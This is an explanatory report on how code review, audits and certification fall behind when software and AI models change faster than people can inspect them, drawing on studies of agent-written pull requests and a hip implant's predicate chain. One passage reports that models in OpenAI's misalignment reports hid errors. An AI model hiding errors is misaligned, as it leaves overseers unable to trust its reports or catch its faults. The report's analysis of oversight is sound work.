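# Overseeing software and AI models that change faster than they can be inspected

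## What does it mean for something to change faster than it can be inspected?

Software oversight means checking that a program does what the people who depend on it need, and nothing they would object to. In code review, one engineer reads another's proposed change before it is added to the product. In an audit, a team examines the whole product against a list of requirements and writes a report. In certification, a regulator or another outside body vouches that the product meets a standard, often for years. All three now apply to AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

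Each activity yields a finding about the product on a particular day, and people keep relying on it afterwards. That works if the product stays unchanged for long enough. In this report, the artifact is the thing under oversight, whether a program, a model or a system built from both, and a version is the artifact as it stands between one change and the next. The purpose of oversight is assurance, or justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the artifact has some required property, such as never showing one customer's records to another. If versions follow each other quickly enough, the evidence concerns one version while customers use a later one.

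This has become a pressing problem because AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out multi-step tasks, now write code in bulk. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, went from about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

### How a code change reaches users

Programmers keep a program's text in a version control system, which stores every past state of every file. The version control chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes such a system as a function that takes a file name, a time and a branch (a parallel line of development) and returns the file's contents. Most teams treat one branch, usually called trunk or main, as authoritative. The latest state of that branch is the current version, and a change counts as done once it is there.

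The author of a change works on a separate copy. Comparing that copy with the shared code gives the diff, the exact list of lines added, removed or altered. The version on the other side of the comparison is the baseline. The author then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the diff to the shared code and gives others a place to discuss it. (Engineers at Meta call the request itself a diff.)

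At Google, reviewers then comment on the diff, and the author uploads revised snapshots until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google asks for three judgements: that the code is correct and understandable, that it belongs in this part of the codebase, and that it follows the style of its programming language. One person can often make all three. Google concedes that mandatory review slows changes, and it values review more for keeping the code understandable to the engineers who will maintain it than for catching bugs.

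Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, reviewed 50 documents about how practitioners are responding to agent-written code and distinguished five roles that pull requests fill. A pull request groups changes for testing and merging, lets people inspect them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and who approved them, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. A team that stops reading pull requests may therefore lose some of these other functions as well as a way to catch bugs.

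Continuous integration (CI) also checks every change by automatically building the program and running its tests. When the checks pass and the necessary people have approved, a person or an automated tool merges the change into the shared code, which engineers also call landing it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a current example. Claude writes about 90% of the product's own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the checks a typical change goes through. Before any pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff afresh. CI then runs on the pull request, AI reviewers look for bugs and security flaws, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. An approved change enters a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest main branch with the change applied. This second run is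 needed because other changes have landed since the first, which therefore tested a combination of code that no longer exists.

The team initially hides a merged change behind a flag, a switch that turns the new behaviour on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees try the change first, then users on the fast-moving "latest" channel, and finally users on the stable channel. In a staged release like this, the developer gives the new version to a few users first and widens the group only if measurements stay good. If they don't, engineers turn off the flag or revert the change by undoing the merge.

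Most of these methods did not begin with AI. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, which draws on data from 2014 and 2015, already describes tests before merging, flags, and a system that automatically undoes changes that break many builds.

### How a model changes

A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Retraining repeats that process, usually with different data or a different design, and produces new weights. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights through further training on a smaller set of examples. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words) or changing the serving software (the programs that run the model and pass text in and out).

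Some of these changes leave a record that people can read. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned the prompts Anthropic publishes into dated files, so anyone can see which sentences were added or removed between two models. Two sets of weights can also be compared, but the result is a list of changed numbers, often billions of them, which nobody can read the way they read code.

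Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 show how much can change while a model's weights stay the same. On March 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users faced long delays. On March 26 it shipped a caching optimisation with a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of user complaints to these changes, all of which the company had fixed or withdrawn by April 20.

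The changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic struggled to distinguish the first reports from the usual complaints. Its own tests did not reproduce the faults at first. One reason, according to InfoQ (2026), was that employees were using different builds from the public.

Drift means any change over time in an artifact's behaviour or in the conditions of its use. In version drift, a model's name still refers to the same model, but the developer serves it differently, as happened here. In product drift, the developer has replaced or withdrawn the model behind the name.

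### When changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them

Inspection capacity is the number of changes that reviewers can properly examine in a given time. If a hypothetical team can inspect 100 changes a day and 120 arrive, its backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one at the back of the line waits two days before anyone opens it. If arrivals then fall to 90 a day, the team can clear only ten changes from the backlog each day, so it needs 20 days to catch up, twice as long as the backlog took to build.

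Delay sets in well before arrivals exceed capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the time each one needs varies at random around an average. If capacity is μ changes a day and arrivals average λ a day, with λ below μ, then the average time a change spends waiting and under review is 1/(μ − λ) days. With capacity fixed at 100:

| Arrivals per day | Average time until review is finished | Average number waiting or under review |
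| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.02 day (about 10 minutes of an 8-hour day) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 120 | no stable average | grows by 20 a day |

Going from 90 to 99 arrivals adds a tenth to the work but multiplies the delay by ten, because changes arrive in bunches. Reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet hour to clear a later rush, and at 99 arrivals they have almost no spare capacity to catch up after a busy morning. Real teams have several reviewers and changes of very uneven size, so their figures will differ, but delay still climbs steeply as they near full capacity. Revision also adds to the load. If the average change needs two readings, a team that can do 100 readings a day can handle only 50 changes.

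The arithmetic treats "properly examine" as a fixed standard, which is probably its least realistic assumption. People under pressure read less carefully, so the queue stays short while the inspection becomes less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found this at a software company that had set out to double its output of merged pull requests. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and human approvals increasingly came without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, but those counts can't show whether the lost scrutiny had been catching little or had been catching problems that don't show up as reverts.

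An unread change matters more when an AI agent wrote it. Nobody fully understands what such a system is aiming at or how it goes wrong, so a reviewer has less reason to assume that the unread part resembles the part someone read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. The cases included systems that hid errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). This does not mean that agents' code is worse on average. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects were no more likely than human ones to contain security smells, which are patterns that often accompany vulnerabilities.

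### When the audit ends after the version it describes has gone

A team might review every change on time and still have no up-to-date answer to a question about the whole artifact. Suppose one change makes a program log each customer's request in full, for debugging, and a week later another lets support staff download the logs. Each change looks reasonable on its own, but together they expose customers' records to people who should not see them. A reviewer who sees one diff at a time can easily miss this. Audits are meant to catch such problems, but they take time.

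Suppose an audit lasts 10 working days and the team merges 50 changes a day. The auditors must choose one version to examine when they start, because otherwise what they are examining would keep changing. When they deliver their report, it is already 500 changes behind the current version. If they begin the next audit immediately, the first report will be 1,000 changes behind just before the second is delivered.

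Adding auditors makes reports more current only if they can divide a single audit among them and finish it sooner. Ten teams, each starting a day after the last, would deliver a report every day, but each report would still be 500 changes old on delivery. A review backlog is different because a second competent reader adds capacity.

A report that is 500 changes out of date may still be right, but its findings are stale evidence, meaning that they were true of an earlier version and nobody has shown that they hold for the current one. How much this matters depends on how likely a change is to invalidate a finding. If each change independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of invalidating it, the chance that none of the 500 has done so is about 61% (0.999^500). If each has a 1 in 100 chance, that falls below 1%. In practice, auditors seldom know which figure is closer, and the changes are not independent.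 The number of changes is also not always a good measure of how much a system has changed, since a single retraining can alter a model more than hundreds of small code changes alter a program.

### The possible responses

One response is to examine less per change. Reviewers already do this when they read only the diff instead of the whole program. A team can go further and reserve human review for risky changes, as 14 of the 50 documents in Treude and Baltes' review describe. Incremental verification redoes only the parts of a mathematical proof or automated analysis that a change could have affected, and reuses earlier results for the rest. The same effort then covers more changes, provided the method for deciding what to skip is sound.

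Teams can raise inspection capacity by adding reviewers, adding automated tests, or having AI systems read the changes. According to Wang, the Claude Code team has moved most of its reading to machines. Added capacity reduces the backlog directly, but it helps with stale audits only where it shortens each audit.

Teams can also accept that some bad changes will get through and limit the harm with staged releases, feature flags and quick reverts. This doesn't reduce the backlog or make the audit more recent. It works for faults that appear early and that a revert can fix, but not for harm such as a leak of customer records, which a revert can't undo.

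When evidence goes out of date quickly, auditors need findings that stay valid for longer. An auditor might show that a property holds for every version within stated limits, so that most later changes don't invalidate the finding. Regulation can do something similar through a predetermined change plan, in which the developer lists future changes, with the tests and limits for each, and the regulator or certifier approves the list in advance.

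The remaining response is to slow the changes, which eases both problems but delays whatever benefits the changes would bring. Open-source projects have begun doing this by restricting who may submit code. For example, the Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Treude and Baltes found restriction in actual use more often than any other response, but none of the measurements in their documents tested whether it, or any alternative, improves review.

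Google had adopted the same remedy a decade earlier. Its tool Rosie split large clean-ups of the codebase into many small patches and sent each to the appropriate reviewers, who then had a steady stream of simple changes to review. In 2013 the company set up a committee to decide whether each proposed clean-up was worth the reviewers' time, and the number of changes sent through Rosie fell the following year.

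## How large is the gap between change and inspection now?

Reading every change that Anthropic merges would now occupy hundreds of people full-time. If each change takes ten minutes to read, 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. At May's rate of about 2,500 a day, 52 people could have kept up. The ten minutes is an assumption, but even at three minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 188 people a full day.

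The May and September rates aren't quite comparable. The May rate is an average, but 30,000 looks more like a very busy day in September than a typical one. Anthropic's chart of daily merges shows about 17,000 in early September, which would take 354 readers to inspect, and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The company also changed what it counts in late May, when it began replacing pull requests with change requests in its own review system, Antique. If engineers and agents split their work into smaller changes in Antique, that explains part of the twelvefold rise. But the switch was almost complete by mid-July, when weekday merges stood at 6,000 to 8,000, and most of the rise to the peak came in the next eight weeks.

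Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Willison, who added model release dates to the merge chart, guesses that the stronger Fable and Mythos models are a key reason for the acceleration. Much of the checking is also automated. Anthropic's CI fetches the code about 25 million times a day, roughly 800 times for every merged change.

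### Growth at other companies

Other companies report smaller increases. The number of code changes Spotify merges each month more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by reviewing its quality controls, including its tests and its ability to undo bad releases.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The diffs that people merged also contained 105.9% more lines on average. If both averages applied to the same developers, each would produce about three times as many lines as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1).

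Over the same year, the share of Meta's diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Until then, reviewer capacity and better tools had kept delays acceptable. Adams and colleagues cite these trends as the reason Meta built an automated review system, so they had some incentive to choose measures that show strain. Still, the size and number of diffs are simple counts, and both rose steeply.

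LeadDev, a media company for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. Asked for the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 45% chose review capacity. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and it sells an AI code review product that addresses a shortage of reviewers. Among respondents, 38% said that review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said that review cycles had sped up.

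### What happens when a firm adopts coding agents

None of these figures separates the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time. Hiring, a new product or a change in how teams divide their work could also raise the number of pull requests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tried to isolate AI's effect with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks its customers' engineering teams. The data cover code, tasks, calendars and when each firm adopted AI tools.

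Chen and Stratton compared hundreds of firms that adopted coding agents at different times, using a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between February and June, the first firm's pull requests rise from 100 to 140 a week and the second's from 100 to 110. The method uses the second firm's increase to estimate what would have happened at the first without agents, so it attributes 30 of the first firm's 40 extra weekly pull requests to adoption.

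The method works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take some firms much longer than others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing. A firm that bought agents because it was about to start a large project would violate the assumption. The method also counts a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tools, so the estimates probably understate the effect on a heavy user.

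Chen and Stratton have revised the paper as new data arrived. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, with data up to March. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November 14 version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August. The estimates changed along with the sample; the estimated rise in pull requests, for example, was 23% in the August version and 35.7% in the November one. All the estimates in the table come from the November version.

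| Outcome after a firm adopts coding agents | Estimated change |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Duration of the review itself | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Finished tasks rose much less than pull requests did. A finished task is an issue a team marks as resolved in Jira, a widely used task tracker, usually once the code is in use. Some of the extra code was presumably waiting, going back for revision or doing less per pull request. The August version does report that a larger share of code updates needed revision, and in Chen and Stratton's model of software production, the delay comes from the lower quality of submissions as well as their number.

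*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same narrowing in a different setting. In its data, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives the corresponding gains as only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, this means that a 10% fall in the price of AI effort relative to human effort raises its relative use by only about 2.5%. Cheaper coding therefore does little to replace the human work that follows it, including review.

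The firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved people towards review. Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Lines of code grew by almost the same percentage as review labour, so on these averages the firms spent about as much review effort per line as before, but pull requests still waited longer.

One likely reason is that reviewers aren't interchangeable. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A firm can reassign an engineer in a day, but learning an unfamiliar part of a large program takes much longer. AI reviewers had not removed this constraint. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

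### Has review become a rubber stamp?

At these firms, approvals have become slower and reviewers leave more comments. We would expect the opposite if reviewers had stopped reading and were approving whatever arrived, as many engineers suspect. Woodruff argued that they had in an essay published two days before the summary of Chen and Stratton's paper, then withdrew the claim after reading it.

A review can take longer without being more careful, since a pull request can sit half-read while its reviewer does other work. The rise in comments is better evidence of careful review, because a reviewer usually has to find something to comment on. But AI tools wrote some of those comments, and an average across 655 firms can hide firms where scrutiny fell, as it seems to have done at the company He and colleagues studied. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most,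 as Woodruff points out, so the results may not apply to firms that don't track their engineers' work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) used public repositories, rather than data from analytics customers, to measure how often projects merged pull requests with no human review. In the average project, this happened to 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of human ones. The rate for agents was highest in the early months and then fell. Much of the gap in public projects therefore has little to do with agents, since human changes went in without a recorded review almost as often.

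Agents' pull requests still got a lighter review in that study, moving through faster and with less discussion per changed line, although the difference in speed was shrinking. In some cases, the only human who looked at the code was the person who had asked the agent for it. That counts as independent review only if the agent is considered the author, because otherwise the person is reviewing their own work.

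*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) is less reassuring because it separates human reviewers from automated ones. About 71% of agents' pull requests received some review, but AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of those, so only about 30% of agents' pull requests had any recorded human review. That 30% is much lower than the figure from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, partly because that study gives every project equal weight and looks only at merged changes. AI-only review was nearly as common for human pull requests, at 52.9% of those reviewed. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human pull requests, so counting human comments overstates how much people examined the code.

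Approval without comment is even more common. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers manually inspected 364 merged pull requests from agents and found that 79.1% had no feedback that led to a revision and no commits from a reviewer. The rate varied widely by agent. Reviewers asked for or made changes in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex supplied nearly half the sample, so the overall figure depends heavily on how people used that tool. A reviewer may also read a good change closely, have nothing to add, and leave no record of the inspection.

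Where code review has become lighter, agents may not be the cause. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Agents were associated with 76.8% longer pull request descriptions and slightly better testing. Some developers in the comparison group may have been using AI in less visible ways, in which case the study would miss part of AI's effect.

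LeadDev's survey suggests that developers often review AI-generated code without fully understanding it. 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all of this code before merging it. But 58% said that they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the program's overall design and how much damage it could do. Approval times and comment counts would not reveal this problem, because a reviewer can spend a long time on a diff and leave several useful comments but still miss how it will affect the rest of the system.

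In firms with established review processes, longer review queues have so far been a more common result than cursory approval. In public projects, a large minority of changes get no human review, but that was also true of human-written changes. These studies therefore don't support the claim that review has generally become a formality.

### Do more faults get through?

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and their estimate was slightly negative. Since the firms were producing more code, this suggests that review and testing were catching most of the additional bugs. But bug reports cover only the bugs that someone noticed and filed, and a count treats a misaligned button the same as a fault that took a service down for hours. The paper contains no data on outages, though in one of its 21 interviews an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated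 code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics, reports a much worse outcome, based on two years of records from 22,000 developers. According to a summary by Hyrax (2026), bugs per developer rose 54%, incidents per pull request rose 243%, merges with no review rose 31.3%, and the median time in review rose 441.5%. Unreviewed merges and review times can rise together because a team under pressure can let some changes skip review while the rest wait longer.

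Faros's bug figure is hard to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's. Chen and Stratton's design is stronger for measuring AI's effect because it compares adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Faros's comparison over two years also reflects anything else that changed, including how diligently teams record bugs. But Faros has incident data, and Chen and Stratton don't. The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges is hard to interpret without the starting level. If 10% of merges had no review before, about 13% would have none now.

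DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has also found signs of instability. Its annual report (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as higher throughput, often with less stability, meaning that changes fail more frequently once they are in use. Earlier results had also linked greater AI use to slower delivery, but according to TechTarget (2025), that association had disappeared.

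DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on the return from investing in AI. In the report's model, as *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes it, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. If a team also went from 100 to 136 changes a month, about the increase Chen and Stratton estimate for pull requests, its failures would rise from five a month to about eight. The report also gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. This is probably the same measurement as Faros's 243%, since the figures are so close, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

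Better measurements would have to come from the companies, and many aren't collecting them. In LeadDev's survey, 30% of respondents said their organisation tracks how much AI text it pays for, but only 22% said it tracks defects that reach users. Another 24% said it tracks no review metrics.

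## When is it enough to inspect only what changed?

When a reviewer approves a diff, the team treats the whole new version as acceptable, although nobody has reread the rest of the program. Teams could hardly review code without this shortcut, because rereading a million-line program after every 20-line change would mean reading 50,000 times as much.

The reasoning behind the shortcut has the form of a mathematical induction, which proves that something is true of a whole series by showing that it is true of the first member and that each member passes it on to the next. Here, someone examines one version in full and finds it acceptable. If every approved change turns an acceptable version into another acceptable version, then all later versions are acceptable too, however many there are. For any single change, the step from the old version to the new one depends on four premises:

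- The old version was acceptable.
- The diff shows the whole change.
- The effects of the change stay within the code that the reviewer examines.
- The requirements and the program's surroundings are the same as before.

If all four premises are true and the reviewer judges the code correctly, it is enough to inspect only what changed. But each premise can fail in ordinary code, often with no sign in the diff.

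### How the premises fail

Take a hypothetical company whose program manages invoices. One function fetches a customer's invoices, and a programmer changes its default setting so that archived ones no longer clutter the screen:

```python
# before
def get_invoices(customer, include_archived=True):

# after
def get_invoices(customer, include_archived=False):
```

The reviewer checks that the screen looks right and approves. But a tax report in another part of the program, which nobody has edited for years, contains this line:

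```python
tax_due = sum(invoice.tax for invoice in get_invoices(customer))
```

The line relied on the old default, so the report now leaves out archived invoices and understates the tax. The diff showed the whole change, but the change affected code that the reviewer never opened. A search for every use of the function would have found this line, but not a use in another company's program. Automated analysis can trace many such effects, but not all.

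Like the logging and download changes that together exposed customers' records, two changes can also be safe separately and faulty in combination. Suppose the function `get_price` returns dollars. One programmer makes it return cents and corrects every existing use. On the same day, a colleague working from the same baseline adds a new use:

```python
charge_in_cents(card, get_price(item) * 100)
```

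Two changes can each be correct against the version their reviewer saw and still cause a fault when combined. For example, a version control system may merge them without reporting a conflict because they alter different lines, and the program may then charge $2,000 for a $20 item. Whichever change merges second is added to a version its reviewer never considered. A merge queue catches this fault only if one of its tests checks the amount charged.

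Most programs also depend on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. The company's list of libraries might include this line:

```
payments-lib >= 2.0
```

Suppose a company's billing software depends on an outside library, and its configuration lets the build system accept version 2.0 or anything newer. If the maintainers release version 2.1 with a different rounding rule, the company's next build adopts it, and invoice totals change without any diff in the company's own code. The company can require exactly version 2.0 so that every upgrade goes through review. But its reviewers will then see only a changed version number, while the library update may include thousands of changed lines in the maintainers' repository.

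Unchanged code can become wrong when the world around it changes. If a new privacy rule lets companies keep records for only seven years, the setting `KEEP_RECORDS_YEARS = 10` becomes unlawful, but nothing in the program prompts anyone to look at that line again.

Diff review assumes that the old version was acceptable, and this is probably the easiest of its assumptions to take for granted. If a program has always allowed unlimited password guesses, careful reviews of other changes will leave that weakness in place. At best, diff review establishes that the new version is no worse than the last. For many long-lived programs, nobody has ever examined a complete version, so reviewers have no version known to be acceptable to start from.

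The argument for inspecting only what changed is even weaker for AI models. Comparing two sets of weights shows the whole change, but a retrained model may behave differently on any input, so a reviewer can't safely skip any of its behavior. Even a readable diff may reveal little about how much behavior the change affects. For example, an instruction to be less wordy helped make Claude Code worse at coding.

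In ordinary software, the evidence needed to spot a bug often lies outside the diff. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,800 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed to the pull requests that introduced them. An AI model judged that the diff alone was enough to reveal 46.1% of the bugs in public projects but only 22.8% of those in two large company codebases. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. The AI's labels matched human ones reasonably well, but the sample was only 40, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also cover only changes that introduced a bug. Most changes may well be harmless, but a reviewer who reads only the diff will struggle to catch many of those that aren't.

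### What human reviewers find

Code review used to be more thorough. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which members of a small team prepared separately, then met to go through the code and record each defect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that these inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. But they were slow and required everyone to meet, and most organisations have since moved to written comments on a diff.

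Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter method at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched 17 developers review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. For 44% of the programmers, finding defects was the main reason for review, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. Most of these pointed out small logical errors, such as a wrong condition. Only six comments were about high-level problems, and five were about security. Suggestions for making the code cleaner or easier to read made up 29% of the comments.

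The likely reason is that finding defects requires the most understanding. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and one explained that reviewing even a small change often meant reading far more code than the diff contained. Reviewers who already knew the files gave deeper comments and found subtler faults. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance is risky for teams.

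*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes an even lighter process at Google, using records of nine million changes. The median change altered 24 lines, most changes had a single reviewer, and the median review took under four hours. When the researchers asked 44 developers about a change they had recently written, only two said the comments had found a bug, although all 44 considered review at Google valuable.

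Neither result measures what share of bugs reviewers catch. To know that, we would also have to count the bugs they miss, since even a perfect reviewer will seldom find a bug if most changes contain none. Yang and colleagues took half the bugs in their public collection from review comments and half from later fixes, so their statement that humans caught 50% of them reflects how they sampled. Their data are more informative about which bugs people catch. People did better than AI reviewers on problems that make code hard to maintain and worse on severe bugs.

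Google's process also depended on a balance between authors and reviewers. It handled about 20,000 changes each workday, but more than 25,000 people shared the work, and the median developer wrote three changes a week and reviewed four. Coding agents upset this balance by adding authors without adding people to review their work.

### Does it help to keep changes small?

Google encourages its engineers to make small changes, partly because earlier research found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes grow. At Meta, by contrast, the average merged diff more than doubled in length in a year.

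Yang and colleagues measured how diff size affects AI reviewers' ability to catch bugs. Each increase of one standard deviation in diff size, on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of catching the bug by 0.59. A reviewer that caught 60% of bugs in diffs of average size would catch about 47% in diffs one standard deviation larger. Bugs were also harder to catch in diffs that mixed several kinds of change, such as program code, tests and configuration. These effects may be larger or smaller for people, but the researchers tested size and mixture because studies of human reviewers had already identified both as obstacles.

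The simplest remedy is to limit the size or scope of a change. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to request a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files, or if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence. This works well when the parts are independent. But if an author splits one design into ten pull requests, a fault in how the pieces interact may not be visible in any single diff. Reviewers will probably make fewer mistakes about the code they see, but more of its effects will fall outside that code.

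Small changes also don't solve the problem of duplicated code, which agents seem to produce more often than people do. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared every new function in each pull request with every function already in the project and recorded the closest match. They used a model that converts functions into lists of numbers, which are similar when the functions do similar jobs, even if their wording differs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and human ones 0.15. This doesn't mean that agents duplicated twice as much code. The comparison also covered only 617 pull requests in one Python project, crewAI, so other projects may differ.

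A diff is a poor place to look for a duplicated function because it does not contain the original. The new copy may work perfectly, but problems start when someone later fixes a bug in one copy and misses the other. GitHub's guide recommends searching the project for an equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function. Otherwise, agents may find the duplicate, treat it as a pattern and copy it again.

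Huang and colleagues think reviewers overlook the duplicates. In a wider set of Python projects, they found that reviewers' comments were more often neutral or positive in tone when an agent had written the code. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss duplicates. They may see no point in getting angry with a machine, and the study did not test whether they had noticed particular duplicates.

Reviewers do sometimes look beyond the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher because Farrag's automated method misses many references. The odds that a comment named such code rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, mostly between small and mid-sized projects. The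 pattern for human pull requests was similar. However, we can't tell from comments whether reviewers who left none looked beyond the diff, and in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests had any review comments.

### How small errors accumulate

Even when all four premises hold, reviewers make mistakes, and the induction doesn't account for them. If each approved change independently has a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious fault, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 changes hides one, by the same arithmetic as for an ageing audit. For n changes that each have a chance p of hiding a fault, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

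| Chance of a hidden fault per change | After 100 changes | After 1,000 changes | After 30,000 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |

Anthropic merged roughly thirty thousand changes on its busiest day in September. A team that starts merging ten times as many changes must let through a tenth as many faults per change to keep its risk the same.

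Real faults aren't independent. If one agent writes many changes and misunderstands the same requirement in all of them, the faults will come in clusters. For a given average number of faults, clustering makes a run with no faults more likely, but a run with faults will contain more of them. The table gives the chance that a fault has entered the program at some point. The chance that one is still there is lower, because later changes will remove some faults, either by accident or because someone noticed them.

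Quality can also decline without any reviewer making a mistake. Suppose a team tests each release on a set of tasks and allows it to score up to 0.5 points below the last one. Some tolerance is sensible because scores vary by chance and a stricter rule would block harmless releases. But if 50 releases in a row each lost the permitted half point, a product that started at 90 would end at 65. In practice some releases would improve the score, but the rule doesn't limit the total decline.

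A fixed baseline closes this gap. The team keeps one well-examined version, and each new release must score no more than, say, two points below it and also pass the comparison with the previous release. If each release loses half a point, the fifth one fails. The team will eventually have to replace the baseline as the product and its requirements change, but replacing it every time a release fails would let small losses accumulate again, as they do when each version is compared only with the last.

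### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A fixed baseline is useful only if it was good to begin with. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) investigates a hip implant that reached patients through a long chain of comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell many devices without a clinical study if they show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called a predicate, which may itself have qualified by comparison with something older. The FDA's finding means only that the new device is at least as safe and effective as its predicate.

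In July 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in this way. Two years later, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of these implants needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the device worldwide in 2010.

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because these hips needed repeat surgery much more often than other designs. The first version in the induction was therefore unacceptable, and comparing the ASR XL directly with those originals would not have exposed the problem.

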